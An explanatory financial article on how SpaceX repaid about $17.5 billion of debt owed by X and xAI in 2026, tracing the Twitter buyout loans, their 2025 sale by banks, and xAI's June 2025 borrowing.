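# The repayment of $17.5 billion of debt owed by Elon Musk's X and xAI

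## The March 2026 report and the companies behind the debt

In March 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, paid off about $17.5 billion of debt owed by two other Musk companies, the social network X, formerly called Twitter, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX had bought xAI a month earlier, and X came with it. To make the payment, SpaceX took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term funding. In June it sold shares to the public for the first time.

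News of the repayment came out well before the explanation for it. On the evening of 2 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, the bank that had arranged both companies' borrowing, was telling their lenders to expect repayment in full. The Indian news site ThePrint republished the full text as *Elon Musk’s X and xAI to repay $17.5 billion debt in full* (2026). About $12.5 billion of the total dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter, and xAI had borrowed the other $5 billion in June 2025. According to Bloomberg, xAI would buy back part of the debt, $3 billion of bonds, at $1.17 for every dollar it had borrowed.

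Bloomberg's sources did not know where the money would come from, and neither company seemed likely to have $17.5 billion to spare. Bloomberg reported that xAI was using up about $1 billion of cash a month and that X was spending tens of millions a month on its debt.

Nearly all of this came from people Bloomberg did not name. Morgan Stanley declined to comment, and X and xAI did not respond. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *Elon Musk's X, xAI plan to repay $17.5 billion in debt*, and added in a longer version that it could not verify it. The only public evidence was a jump in the market price of xAI's bonds that Monday, of about 3 cents to about 117 cents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the traders may have been the lenders who had heard from Morgan Stanley.

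### What SpaceX later confirmed

SpaceX itself provided firm evidence in its *S-1/A*, an amended registration document. A company must file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it can sell shares to the American public, and a false statement in it can expose the company to lawsuits. The *S-1/A* listed five debts of X and xAI that SpaceX had repaid. Four were term loans, which are for a fixed sum repayable by a set date, and the fifth was the issue of bonds, which SpaceX calls notes. The principal is the sum still owed, excluding interest and penalties.

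| Debt | Principal at end of 2025 ($ million) | Interest rate | Repaid in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's "B-1" term loan | 6,504 | floating | 2 March |
| X's "B-3" term loan | 5,966 | fixed | 2 March |
| xAI's fixed-rate term loan | 995 | fixed | 2 March |
| xAI's floating-rate term loan | 995 | floating | 2 March |
| xAI's notes | 3,000 | fixed | 5 March |
| Total | 17,460 | | |

Bloomberg was therefore right about the total and the split between the two companies. The price it reported for the notes was also right. SpaceX paid a $518 million penalty on $3 billion of principal, or a little over 117 cents on the dollar in total. Bloomberg's account of what Morgan Stanley told the lenders, and when, still relies on unnamed sources.

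Bloomberg described a plan to repay the debt, but SpaceX repaid the four term loans, $14.46 billion or about 83 percent of the total, on the day the story ran. SpaceX, the new parent of X and xAI, provided the money, although the lenders had heard that X and xAI would repay the debt themselves.

"In full" applies only to the five debts. Reuters was too broad when it paraphrased the plan as X and xAI paying back everything they owed. SpaceX's accounts for the end of 2025 show another $4.6 billion of borrowing, nearly all of it tied to xAI's computing equipment, plus $27 million of old Twitter notes, and the March repayment covered neither.

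The public waited seven weeks to learn the source of the money. SpaceX had filed confidentially with the SEC on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Reuters saw excerpts of the filing and disclosed the $20 billion bridge loan on 23 April, in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX published the filing on 20 May.

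### How X and xAI came to belong to SpaceX

Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 for $44 billion, partly with borrowed money that became the company's own debt, and renamed it X the following year. xAI began as a separate business in March 2023. The two companies had different investors and, at that stage, no shared debt, but Musk held a majority of the votes in both, as he did in SpaceX.

On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, paying entirely in its own shares. Musk announced the deal in a post on X, which Mazumdaru (2025) quoted in *Elon Musk sells X to his AI company xAI*. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which he calculated as "$45B less $12B debt".

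Musk valued X at $45 billion before subtracting its $12 billion of debt. Lenders have to be paid before owners, so on his numbers the shares were worth the remaining $33 billion. xAI bought the shares, and the $12 billion remained a debt of X, owed to the same lenders and backed by the same assets. This is why news reports of the deal seem to disagree about the price. Mazumdaru gave it as $33 billion, while Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, described a $45 billion price tag that included the debt.

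At those values, the former owners of X would have held about 29 percent of the merged company (33 divided by 113). The deal appealed to the people who had invested in Twitter alongside Musk because, as Bensinger pointed out, it gave them a share in his AI company too. The merged business was named XAI Holdings, and Bloomberg, in *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025), put its value at more than $100 billion before counting the debt.

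It is hard to know how reliable these figures are, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller and no independent party bargained over the price. Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, noted that both companies were private and had no duty to publish their finances. SpaceX's accountants later disregarded the valuations. They treated the 2025 merger and SpaceX's later purchase of xAI as reorganisations of companies under one owner, and carried everything over at its old book value.

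SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, as Gerut reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). SpaceX has since renamed the unit SpaceX Super Intelligence, but most records of the debt use the name xAI. SpaceX's shares were due to start trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

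xAI owns X, SpaceX owns xAI, and SpaceX's shareholders own SpaceX. Because the mergers were treated as reorganisations, SpaceX had to present its past figures as if the three companies had always been one. Its balance sheet for 31 December 2025 therefore includes all the debts of X and xAI, although SpaceX did not own either company until a month later.

### How a company borrows, and who has to pay

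Whether SpaceX had to repay these debts is a separate question from whether they appear in its accounts.

A company can borrow from a bank through a term loan and from investors by selling them notes. Notes differ from a loan mainly in that they come in standard pieces that investors can easily trade, which is why xAI's notes had a market price that moved on the day of Bloomberg's story.

The bank asks for security, so the bakery pledges its building and its ovens. That makes the loan secured debt: if the bakery stops paying, the bank can have those assets sold and take the proceeds. The noteholders get no pledge, so their debt is unsecured. (It can easily be the other way round. xAI's notes were secured, and SpaceX's bridge loan was not.)

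The interest on the two debts is also set differently. The notes pay a fixed 9 percent, or $3.6 million a year. The bank's loan has a floating rate, which is a benchmark plus a margin. The usual benchmark in the United States is SOFR, an average of what financial firms pay to borrow cash overnight against government bonds. If the benchmark is 4 percent and the bank's margin is 3 points, the loan costs 7 percent, or $4.2 million a year, and the bakery's total interest bill is $7.8 million. If the benchmark rises to 5 percent, the loan costs $4.8 million a year, while the notes still cost $3.6 million.

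Suppose the bakery fails, and its building and ovens sell for $50 million and everything else it owns for $10 million. The bank takes the $50 million and is still owed $10 million. For that shortfall, it ranks equally with the noteholders, who are owed $40 million. Only $10 million is left to cover these $50 million of claims, so the bank and the noteholders each get 20 cents on the dollar. In total, the bank recovers $52 million of its $60 million, and the noteholders recover $8 million of their $40 million.

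Lenders consider the risk of default before they lend, and rating agencies estimate how likely it is. Debt with higher ratings is called investment grade. Debt rated below that is called high-yield, or junk, and borrowers have to pay more interest on it because default is more likely. Many pension funds and insurers limit how much high-yield debt they hold, which leaves fewer buyers and tends to raise the cost of borrowing further. Bloomberg described xAI's notes as high-yield.

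Suppose instead that the bakery is still in business, and a supermarket group with $500 million in the bank buys all its shares for $30 million. The bakery still owes the $100 million. A company is a separate legal person from its owners, so if the bakery later fails, its lenders can take what the bakery has but not the supermarket's $500 million. The supermarket loses only the $30 million it paid. Courts occasionally set this rule aside, mostly when an owner has used a company to commit fraud, but lenders do not count on it. A lender who wants the parent to be liable asks it to sign a guarantee.

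The X and xAI debts followed this pattern. X's holding company guaranteed X's two loans, and the lenders had first claim on substantially all the assets of X and its subsidiaries. X.AI Corp., the original AI company, and five of its subsidiaries guaranteed xAI's two loans. The same five subsidiaries guaranteed the notes, along with the holding company that xAI and X had shared since 2025. SpaceX does not list itself as a guarantor of any of the five debts. It had bought the companies that owed the money in February 2026, but owning them did not make it liable for their debts.

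A parent might pay off a subsidiary's debts because it can borrow at a lower interest rate. In the earlier example, the supermarket is a stronger business than the bakery, and lenders will lend it $100 million at 5 percent, or $5 million a year. Using that money to clear the bakery's debts saves the group $2.8 million a year in interest, before any charge for early repayment, and frees the building and the ovens from the bank's claim. But the supermarket now owes the $100 million itself, and the new lenders can pursue the $500 million that the old ones could never reach.

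SpaceX made the same trade on a far larger scale. It was well placed to borrow because it had stayed out of the bond market for years, while X and xAI had borrowed heavily there. SpaceX also had a more urgent reason for the trade than the interest bill, because buying xAI had put it in default on one of its own credit lines.

### Timeline

- 27 October 2022: Musk completes his purchase of Twitter.
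- March 2023: xAI begins operations.
- July 2023: Musk renames Twitter as X.
- 28 March 2025: xAI buys X.
- June 2025: xAI borrows $5 billion.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- 2 March 2026: SpaceX repays the four term loans of X and xAI. Bloomberg reports that repayment is coming.
- 5 March 2026: SpaceX repays xAI's notes.
- 1 April 2026: SpaceX files confidentially for a share sale.
- 23 April 2026: Reuters reveals the bridge loan.
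- 20 May 2026: SpaceX makes its filing public.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading.
- 23 June 2026: SpaceX (2026) announces the pricing of $25 billion of bonds and its intention to repay the bridge loan in full.
- 30 September 2026: SpaceX ends the quarter with $51.3 billion in cash, by the count in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), where it also discloses that it is evaluating a combination with Musk's carmaker Tesla.
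- October 2026: SpaceX is in talks over a proposed $40 billion financing tied to Nvidia chips, according to press reports that EconoTimes summarised in *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). SpaceX has not announced it.

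## The loans X carried from the Twitter buyout

About $12.5 billion of the debt that SpaceX repaid dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter, which was a leveraged buyout. In a leveraged buyout, the buyer sets up a new company with no business of its own, and banks promise to lend it part of the purchase price. On the day of the purchase, the new company merges with the target, which takes on its debts. The target's earnings can pay off the loans if it does well, leaving the buyer with all of a company that he only partly paid for. If it does badly, he can lose what he put in, but the lenders have no claim on the rest of his fortune.

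When Twitter asked its shareholders to approve the sale in July 2022, it told them the deal would take about $46.5 billion, including fees and the repayment of some or all of Twitter's existing debt. Musk committed to provide up to $33.5 billion, and banks led by Morgan Stanley committed to lend $13 billion to his acquisition company. The loans would cover about 28 percent of the cost, a modest share for a buyout, but the interest was heavy for a business of Twitter's size. Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.1 billion, and *Elon Musk's Twitter deal may be the worst leveraged buyout deal* (Hetzner, 2024) put the expected interest at more than $1 billion a year.

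### What the banks lent in October 2022

When the purchase closed on 27 October 2022, the debt had four parts.

| Debt | Amount ($ million) | Claim on assets | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-1 term loan | 6,705 | first lien | SOFR plus 6.50% |
| Revolving line | 500 | first lien | SOFR plus 4.50% on any sum drawn |
| First-lien bridge loan | 3,000 | first lien | SOFR plus 6.75%, rising to a cap of 9.50% |
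| Second-lien bridge loan | 3,000 | second lien | SOFR plus 10.00%, rising to a cap of 13.00% |

The total matches *Elon Musk $13.2 billion Twitter acquisition financing* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the lenders. Most news reports give $13 billion and describe $3 billion of it as unsecured. Reuters' *Banks sell down more X debt* (2025) still did so more than two years after the buyout. Both details come from the original financing plan. By the time the deal closed, the term loan had grown by $205 million, and the lenders of the $3 billion had obtained a claim on Twitter's assets.

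Lawyers call such a claim a lien. Several lenders can hold liens on the same asset, with a fixed order of repayment. Suppose Twitter had failed soon after the purchase, with nothing drawn on the revolving line, and its assets had fetched $11 billion. The first-lien lenders would have taken the $9.7 billion that Twitter owed them. The second-lien lenders would have shared the remaining $1.3 billion, recovering about 43 cents on the dollar. Their loan paid more interest because of this greater risk of loss.

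Twitter could borrow up to $500 million on the revolving line, repay it and borrow again, and it paid a fee of 0.5 percent a year on the unused amount. X owed nothing on the line at the end of 2024. It had to repay about $17 million of the B-1 loan every quarter. Those payments, and a small reduction in the first-lien bridge loan, brought the total down from $12,705 million to $12,537 million by the end of 2024. Some later reports round this to $12.5 billion.

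The banks meant the two bridge loans to last only until they could sell $6 billion of high-yield bonds to replace them. To encourage Twitter to refinance quickly, the agreements raised each loan's margin by half a percentage point every three months, but they also capped the interest rates. With SOFR at 4 percent, the formulas gave rates of 10.75 percent and 14 percent before any increase, so the caps applied more or less from the start. The caps protected Twitter against rising interest rates at the banks' expense.

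### Why the banks could not sell the loans

Banks that arrange buyout loans usually plan to collect a fee and sell the loans within weeks to funds that specialise in risky debt.

Seven banks lent to Twitter. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Barclays and the Japanese bank MUFG promised about 90 percent of the money, according to The Middle Market's *Wall Street Banks Step Up to Finance Musk's Pursuit of Twitter*, and BNP Paribas, Mizuho and Société Générale promised the rest. The agreement, made in April 2022, capped the interest rates on the loans. Central banks kept raising rates through the summer, and by October buyers of risky debt wanted higher returns than the caps allowed.

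A bank can still sell such a loan, but only below face value. The interest rate on the unsecured $3 billion in the original plan was reportedly capped at 11.75 percent. An investor who wants 14 percent a year will pay only about 90 cents on the dollar for an eight-year bond that pays 11.75 percent. Shortly before the purchase closed, Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley-Led Banks Face $500 Million Loss on Twitter Debt* estimated that the banks would lose $500 million or more if they sold at once, up to $400 million of it on the unsecured part. They could not back out because they had agreed to fund the purchase even if they found no buyers for the debt.

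Then Twitter's own business got worse. Advertising had brought in $4.5 billion of its $5.1 billion revenue in 2021, and many advertisers left because they worried about how Musk would moderate the site. In January 2023, as the first interest payment approached, *Twitter revenue reportedly down 40%* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed reports that revenue had fallen by 35 to 40 percent in a year and that more than 500 advertisers had stopped spending. Outsiders could not check these figures at the time because Twitter no longer had to publish accounts.

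SpaceX's filing allows a rough check of X's revenue. SpaceX's AI division, which earned substantially all of its revenue from X in those years, took in $2.96 billion in 2023 and $2.62 billion in 2024. X's 2024 revenue was therefore about half of Twitter's in 2021. Arroyo (2025), in *New financials from Musk’s X debt sale show changing company*, reported that annual interest had passed $1.3 billion by the end of 2024, which was about half of that year's revenue.

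#### How the banks valued what they held

A bank that intends to sell a loan has to record it at market value and report any fall in value as a loss. Nobody was trading Twitter's loans, so each bank asked two or three possible buyers what they might pay and chose a figure its auditor would accept. According to Cyprus Mail's *Musk's banks to book Twitter loan losses, avoid big hits* (2022), a Reuters story, one source expected write-downs of up to 20 percent on the $10 billion of secured loans, while another thought some banks might take only 5 to 10 percent. Yet two sources said buyers would pay no more than 60 cents on the dollar for the secured debt, and less for the rest.

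The gap gave the banks a reason to wait. A bank that valued its loans at 90 cents on the dollar could keep doing so until someone sold, but a single sale at 60 cents would have set a price for every bank. Morgan Stanley, Barclays and Bank of America, which had provided almost 70 percent of the money, reportedly made a pact on selling the loans, which Tully (2023), in *The banks that funded Elon Musk’s $44 billion Twitter deal*, described as a "sell-down letter". Such a letter usually requires a bank that receives an offer for its loans to let the others sell a proportionate share at the same price, so that a hedge fund cannot play one bank off against another. Tully relied on a single source, and the banks declined to comment.

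X gave its lenders so little financial information that they could not put together a proper sales document for buyers. The lenders also wanted a credit rating before they sold the loans, and feared a bad one. In October 2023, the banks expected to lose about $2 billion when they eventually sold, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Twitter Debt Could Come Back to Bite Banks*.

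The banks also considered replacing the riskiest $3 billion of the loans with a loan to Musk personally, backed by his Tesla shares. That would have given them collateral that was much easier to sell if he failed to pay, and would have put his own wealth at risk. Musk said publicly that such loans were best avoided in that economy, and the replacement never happened. His separate talks with the banks about easier terms for X had stalled by August 2024.

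Hetzner reported from PitchBook data that by then the banks had held the debt for longer than any other buyout loans since the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. The previous record was 13 months. Unsold loans tie up capital that a bank could use for new deals. Barclays told its senior merger bankers that their pay for the year would fall by 40 percent, chiefly because of the Twitter loans. Almost a quarter of its 200-plus managing directors left after they were paid.

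### What changed by early 2025

In January 2025 Morgan Stanley began showing investors figures that put X's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 at about $1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *X’s Financials Under Musk Signal Recovery in 2024 After Slide* (2025). Lenders use EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, as a rough measure of the money available to pay them. X's adjusted figure also left out a long list of other costs. Even with those costs left out, X had earned slightly less than its interest bill. Its cash had fallen from $1.4 billion in 2022 to about $400 million.

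Buyers of the debt were looking at a few good months in a bad year. Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $710 million, helped by the US presidential election, and Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley, Banks Shed Bulk of X Debt With $4.7 Billion Deal* (2025) put adjusted revenue for December 40 percent above the previous December. But SpaceX's figures show that its AI division's revenue fell by 11.5 percent over 2024 as a whole. The division's advertising revenue fell by $595 million, which SpaceX attributes to advertisers leaving X.

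X's business alone therefore cannot explain why investors who had offered 60 cents on the dollar in 2023 were paying 97 cents by February 2025. The people who bought and sold the loans gave other reasons. Musk had become a close adviser to President Trump, and investors expected this to help his companies. X also owned a stake in xAI, which had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Natarajan, Ruckin and Benitez reported that the banks were telling potential buyers they would have a claim on that stake, which would give them shares to sell if X could not pay.

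Conditions in the debt market had also improved for sellers. Platt, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) noted in the Financial Times article *Wall Street banks offload $5.5bn in debt linked to Elon Musk’s takeover* that few new buyouts were coming to market and that yields on risky company debt were close to their lowest since 2022. The B-1 loan, by contrast, paid more than 11 percent. Morgan Stanley also let only investors willing to commit large sums see X's figures or meet its executives, and some of these investors felt they had to move quickly.

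### The sales of 2025

Once the banks started selling, they cleared nearly all of the debt within a month and the remainder in April.

| Date in 2025 | Loan | Amount | Price per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | B-1 | $1 billion | 90 to 95 cents |
| 5 February | B-1 | $5.5 billion | 97 cents |
| 13 February | B-3 (new) | $4.74 billion | 100 cents |
| 28 April | B-3 (addition) | $1.23 billion | 98 cents |

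The January sale was a private test of demand, and its buyers included the investment firms Diameter Capital Partners and Darsana Capital Partners. Platt and colleagues also named Citadel, Apollo and Pimco among the investors in the B-1 loan. Reuters reported an initial yield of 11 percent on the February B-1 sale, while the Financial Times reported more than 12 percent. Both figures can be right, because a loan that pays 11 percent on its face value yields more than that to someone who buys it at 97 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full in 2029.

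Demand for the new B-3 loan was strong enough for Morgan Stanley to raise the offering from $2.97 billion to $4.74 billion and still get full price. The banks sold the remaining debt, about $1.2 billion, on Monday 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley-Led Group Frees Itself From X Buyout Debt* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks offload final portion of Musk's X debt* (2025) reported a price of 98 cents on the dollar.

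If the banks bore all of the discounts, they lost between $240 million and $290 million on the four sales, or about 2 percent of the debt. Selling everything at 60 cents on the dollar would have cost them $5 billion. Dataconomy, citing a Bloomberg estimate, reported that they had meanwhile collected about $3 billion of interest. Much of that was not profit, because banks pay for the money they lend. At 5 percent, roughly the benchmark rate for much of this time, funding $12.5 billion costs $625 million a year. The interest still appears to have more than covered both the funding and the discounts. It is harder to estimate how much other business the banks lost while the loans tied up their capital.

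### How the bridge loans became the B-3 loan

In January and early February the banks were selling a loan that X had owed since 2022. The B-3 loan, by contrast, was new. X borrowed it from the banks to pay off the bridge loans, and the banks then sold it to investors. X owed exactly as much afterwards as before, according to SpaceX's figures (in $ million).

| | New B-3 debt | First-lien bridge loan repaid | Second-lien bridge loan repaid |
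| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 4,741 | 2,966 | 1,775 |
| April 2025 | 1,225 | – | 1,225 |
| Total | 5,966 | 2,966 | 3,000 |

The B-3 loan had a fixed rate of 9.50 percent, a first lien, and a repayment date of 27 October 2029, the same as the B-1 loan. X saved nothing on the first-lien bridge loan, which already cost 9.50 percent. It saved 3.5 percentage points on the second-lien loan, or $105 million a year on $3 billion. Arroyo gave the old rate on the last piece as 14 percent, but also reported that X expected to save $43 million a year on it. That is 3.5 points on $1,225 million, which implies an old rate of about 13 percent, consistent with the 13 percent cap in SpaceX's filing.

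X gave up some flexibility in return. It could repay the B-1 loan at any time without charge, but the B-3 loan carried a premium for early repayment, which became expensive in March 2026. X also agreed to pay a $51 million arrangement fee in February 2027, and the banks cut the unused revolving line to zero.

In March 2025, a month before the last part of the swap, BNN Bloomberg's *X plans purchase of last US$1.2 billion buyout debt held by banks* (2025) reported that X intended to buy back the last of the second-lien debt, partly with money from a recent share sale, but had not made a final decision. The sale had raised almost $900 million and, according to Fortune (2025), valued X's equity at about $32 billion. Darsana, which had bought some of the debt in January, took part in the sale. X refinanced the debt instead, so it kept the cash, but SpaceX had $1.2 billion more to repay a year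 later.

#### The lenders who lost their place in the queue

The swap that lowered X's interest rate increased the risk to its other lenders. When investors bought the B-1 loan in January 2025, $3 billion of second-lien debt ranked behind it and would absorb losses first. By the end of April, all of that debt had moved up to rank alongside the B-1 loan. In the earlier example, where X's assets fetch $11 billion, the first-lien lenders got all their money back. After the swap, there was $12.5 billion of first-lien debt, so each first-lien lender would have recovered 88 cents on the dollar.

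Lenders normally expect a fee for agreeing to a change like this. Padbidri and Frumes reported in *X Corp lender pushback against 1L doc amendment fizzles* that X offered none for the April change, and that some of the existing lenders, a group that included Fidelity, Apollo and Davidson Kempner, tried to organise against it but gave up. At least one decided that fighting a company owned by Musk was not worth the trouble, and others were wary of antagonising Morgan Stanley.

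There was also a financial case for letting it go. By April X was reporting EBITDA of $1.455 billion for 2024, well above the $1.2 billion that investors had seen in January for the same year. A source told Padbidri and Frumes that anyone who believed in the business was "very well covered". Neither report explains the higher figure. EBITDA depends heavily on which costs a company leaves out, so the increase does not prove that X had become safer. Even the higher figure was only slightly more than X's interest bill of over $1.3 billion.

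### What stood behind the loans

The B-1 and B-3 loans were secured by nearly everything X owned. At the end of 2025, SpaceX valued those assets on its books at $42.132 billion, more than three times the $12.47 billion X then owed on the two loans.

A carrying amount is the value in a company's accounts, which starts from what someone once paid and falls as the company writes assets off, so it may exceed what the assets would fetch in a forced sale. Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, and within months buyers were offering 60 cents on the dollar for debt with a first claim on the whole company. The carrying amount can also change abruptly. In 2023 the AI division wrote off $3.775 billion, mainly because Musk had renamed Twitter and the old brand had lost its value.

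SpaceX repaid both loans on 2 March 2026, ending the lenders' claim on X before they had to find out what the assets were worth.

### The Twitter notes that SpaceX did not repay

About $27 million of X's debt is older than the buyout. In 2019, Twitter sold $700 million of notes at 3.875 percent interest, due in December 2027. It sold another $1 billion in February 2022, two months before it agreed to Musk's offer. These notes paid 5 percent and are due in March 2030. Twitter's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, said they were for general corporate spending.

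Notes often give their holders the right to sell them back to the company if it changes hands, because a new owner may add a lot of debt, as Musk did. In November 2022 Twitter bought back about $675 million of its 2027 notes and $998 million of its 2030 notes because of the change of control. Holders had good reason to sell, since the notes were unsecured, paid 5 percent or less, and now ranked behind nearly $13 billion of secured loans. The owners of about $25 million of the 2027 notes and $2 million of the 2030 notes kept them.

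SpaceX's filing lists these notes as still outstanding in March 2026, after the repayment that Bloomberg had described as "in full". SpaceX had little to gain by repaying them, because the interest is only about $1.1 million a year and early redemption would require a make-whole premium, which compensates holders for lost interest. The few remaining investors are also safer now, because the secured lenders who ranked ahead of them at X have been repaid.

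## What xAI borrowed in June 2025

On 2 June, five weeks after the banks sold the last of X's buyout debt, Amodeo and Wagner (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley had begun offering investors $5 billion of xAI's debt. xAI had borrowed little before. SpaceX's figures for the end of 2024, which cover X and xAI together, show only $57 million of debt apart from leases and the money X owed.

The sale had three parts, all repayable on 30 June 2030, and xAI had to improve its offer on every one.

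| Debt | Amount ($ million) | Terms in early June | Final terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-rate loan | 1,000 | 12% | 12.50% |
| Floating-rate loan | 1,000 | SOFR plus 7.00%, at 97 cents on the dollar | SOFR plus 7.25%, at 96 cents on the dollar |
| Secured notes | 3,000 | 12% | 12.50% |

Reuters' *Morgan Stanley markets $5 billion for Elon Musk-owned xAI in loans, bonds* (2025) gives the early terms, and Bautzer reported the improved ones on 20 June. At 96 cents on the dollar, xAI received $960 million from the floating-rate loan but owed $1 billion. With SOFR at 4 percent, a lender who bought at that price and held the loan for five years would earn about 12.4 percent a year, almost the same as on the fixed-rate debt.

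SpaceX later confirmed the interest rates but did not give the 96-cent price. Its accounts are consistent with that price, because at the end of 2025 it still had $40 million of borrowing costs to write off on the floating-rate loan and only $4 million on the fixed-rate loan of the same size.

### A sale without a guarantee

Morgan Stanley had guaranteed part of the money for Musk's purchase of Twitter, but it sold xAI's debt on a "best efforts" basis, which means that the bank looks for lenders and the borrower gets only what they agree to lend. If investors wanted a higher interest rate, xAI had to pay it or do without their money.

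xAI's debt sale coincided with a public quarrel between Musk and President Trump, whose friendship had helped to sell X's loans a few months earlier. Reuters noted that Musk's companies could suffer if the government cancelled contracts or grants. *Morgan Stanley Reportedly Widens Search For xAI Debt Buyers After Musk-Trump Rift* (Bose, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the bank was approaching smaller lenders it had initially left out. On 16 June xAI answered some investors' questions with more detailed financial information.

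The next day was the original deadline, and Reuters reported prematurely that the debt had sold in full and on time at about 12 percent. Investors had ordered $7.5 billion, about 1.5 times the amount on offer, while similar junk deals usually attract 2.5 to 3 times. By Friday xAI had extended the deadline by three days and raised its rates. If all those investors had accepted 12 percent, xAI could have sold all the debt without raising rates, so some orders were probably conditional on better terms. Reuters' *Musk's xAI extends deadline and ups yield on bonds following lukewarm demand* (2025) offered much the same explanation.

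The improved terms cost xAI $22.5 million a year in extra interest, plus $10 million from the deeper discount. A failed sale would have been much worse, because xAI had almost run out of cash.

Morgan Stanley announced on 30 June that the deal was complete and had been oversubscribed, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025). Orders were 1.5 times the debt, which counts as oversubscription but is a weak result for a junk deal. Barclays, MUFG and UBS joined Morgan Stanley at the last minute. Bloomberg Law's *Last-Minute Twist on xAI Deal Adds Banks Beyond Morgan Stanley* (2025) reported that xAI had invited them to maintain relationships that might help it borrow again.

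xAI sold the notes privately to a group of large investors, for whom GLAS (2025) acts as trustee. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* (2026) later found funds run by Apollo, Diameter, Fidelity, Great Elm and Vista among the holders of xAI's debt. Funds run by Apollo and Fidelity also held debt of X, so a collapse of Musk's businesses could have hit them twice.

### Why an AI developer paid 12.5 percent

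The average junk bond yielded 7.6 percent in mid-June 2025. xAI paid 4.9 percentage points more on its fixed-rate debt, an extra $196 million a year on $4 billion.

Reuters attributed the difference to xAI's lack of a credit rating, which left investors with little information about its finances. Three bond investors told Reuters they had turned the deal down, one of them because xAI had never made a profit. The banks' two-year struggle with the Twitter loans also deterred investors.

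xAI disclosed that it was using up $1 billion of cash a month and expected to use about $13 billion over the year, according to Arroyo and Shah (2025) in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt*. It had raised $14 billion from shareholders since 2023, but only $4 billion of that was left at the start of 2025, and it expected to spend nearly all of the remainder by the end of June. It was raising $4.3 billion from new shares alongside the $5 billion of debt, and planned to spend more than half of the combined sum within three months.

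xAI told investors to expect revenue of just $500 million in 2025, rising to more than $2 billion in 2026. (The first figure must leave out X, which alone brought in far more.) With SOFR at 4 percent, interest on the new debt came to about $610 million a year. xAI was therefore agreeing to pay its lenders more than it expected to collect from customers that year, before it paid for any staff or chips. OpenAI, by comparison, expected revenue of $12.7 billion.

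Most of the money was going into data centers. Some of xAI's competitors rented their chips and server space, spreading the cost over years, but xAI was buying much of its own equipment and had to pay for it up front. It had built a supercomputer in Memphis called Colossus, which started with 100,000 graphics cards, the chips used to train AI models.

Musk responded on X that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense", but later figures are closer to Bloomberg's account than to his. According to Sacra, internal documents showed that xAI spent $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, or about $870 million a month, a little below the pace of the $13 billion forecast. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, four times its loss in 2024. Its research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion, and about 80 percent of the increase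 came from chip depreciation and spending on computing infrastructure.

The case for lending rested on investors' expectations for xAI. The company forecast a profit by 2027, and potential investors heard that it was worth $80 billion at the end of March 2025. At that valuation, xAI was worth 16 times the $5 billion it borrowed, and shareholders would lose their money before lenders did.

Despite its high valuation, xAI could pay interest only if it kept selling shares or borrowing more. Using up cash at $13 billion a year, it would spend the $10 billion it raised in June in about nine months. The lenders were betting mainly that Musk could keep raising money, and he did. SpaceX put in $2 billion in July, as 9fin reported, and other investors provided $20 billion the following January.

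The rate was also less unusual among AI companies than in the wider junk market. Great Elm Capital, a small investment fund that bought some of xAI's notes, also held two loans to subsidiaries of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. bdcinfo's *Great Elm Capital* (2025) lists the margins on those loans as 6.00 and 9.62 points. The margin on xAI's floating-rate loan was between the two, at 7.25 points.

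### What the lenders could seize

Arroyo and Shah noted that xAI chose ordinary corporate debt over project finance, which some companies use to pay for data centers. In project finance, a separate company owns the site, and the lenders rely on that site's income and equipment. xAI's lenders depended on the whole business instead. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* gives the purpose of the two loans as working capital and general corporate purposes, which left xAI free to choose how to spend the money.

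The loans and notes were secured, and the loans had a first lien. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that other AI companies had pledged their graphics cards to raise money. SpaceX describes the assets that X pledged to its lenders, but for xAI's debt it names only the guarantors.

The main borrower was X.AI LLC, a subsidiary of X.AI Corp. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* names X.AI Co Issuer Corp. as joint issuer of the notes. Five subsidiaries guaranteed all three debts: AIQ Phase, CTC Holding, CTC Property, LLZ Build and MZX Tech. They did so "jointly and severally", meaning lenders could demand the full amount from any of them.

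The guarantors included CTC Property, which had the data-center campus, and MZX Tech, which owned 49.9 percent of Stateline Power, a venture set up to supply the campus with electricity. In a default, the lenders could probably have claimed the campus, the chips that xAI owned and, if the lien covered the usual range of assets, the rights to Grok.

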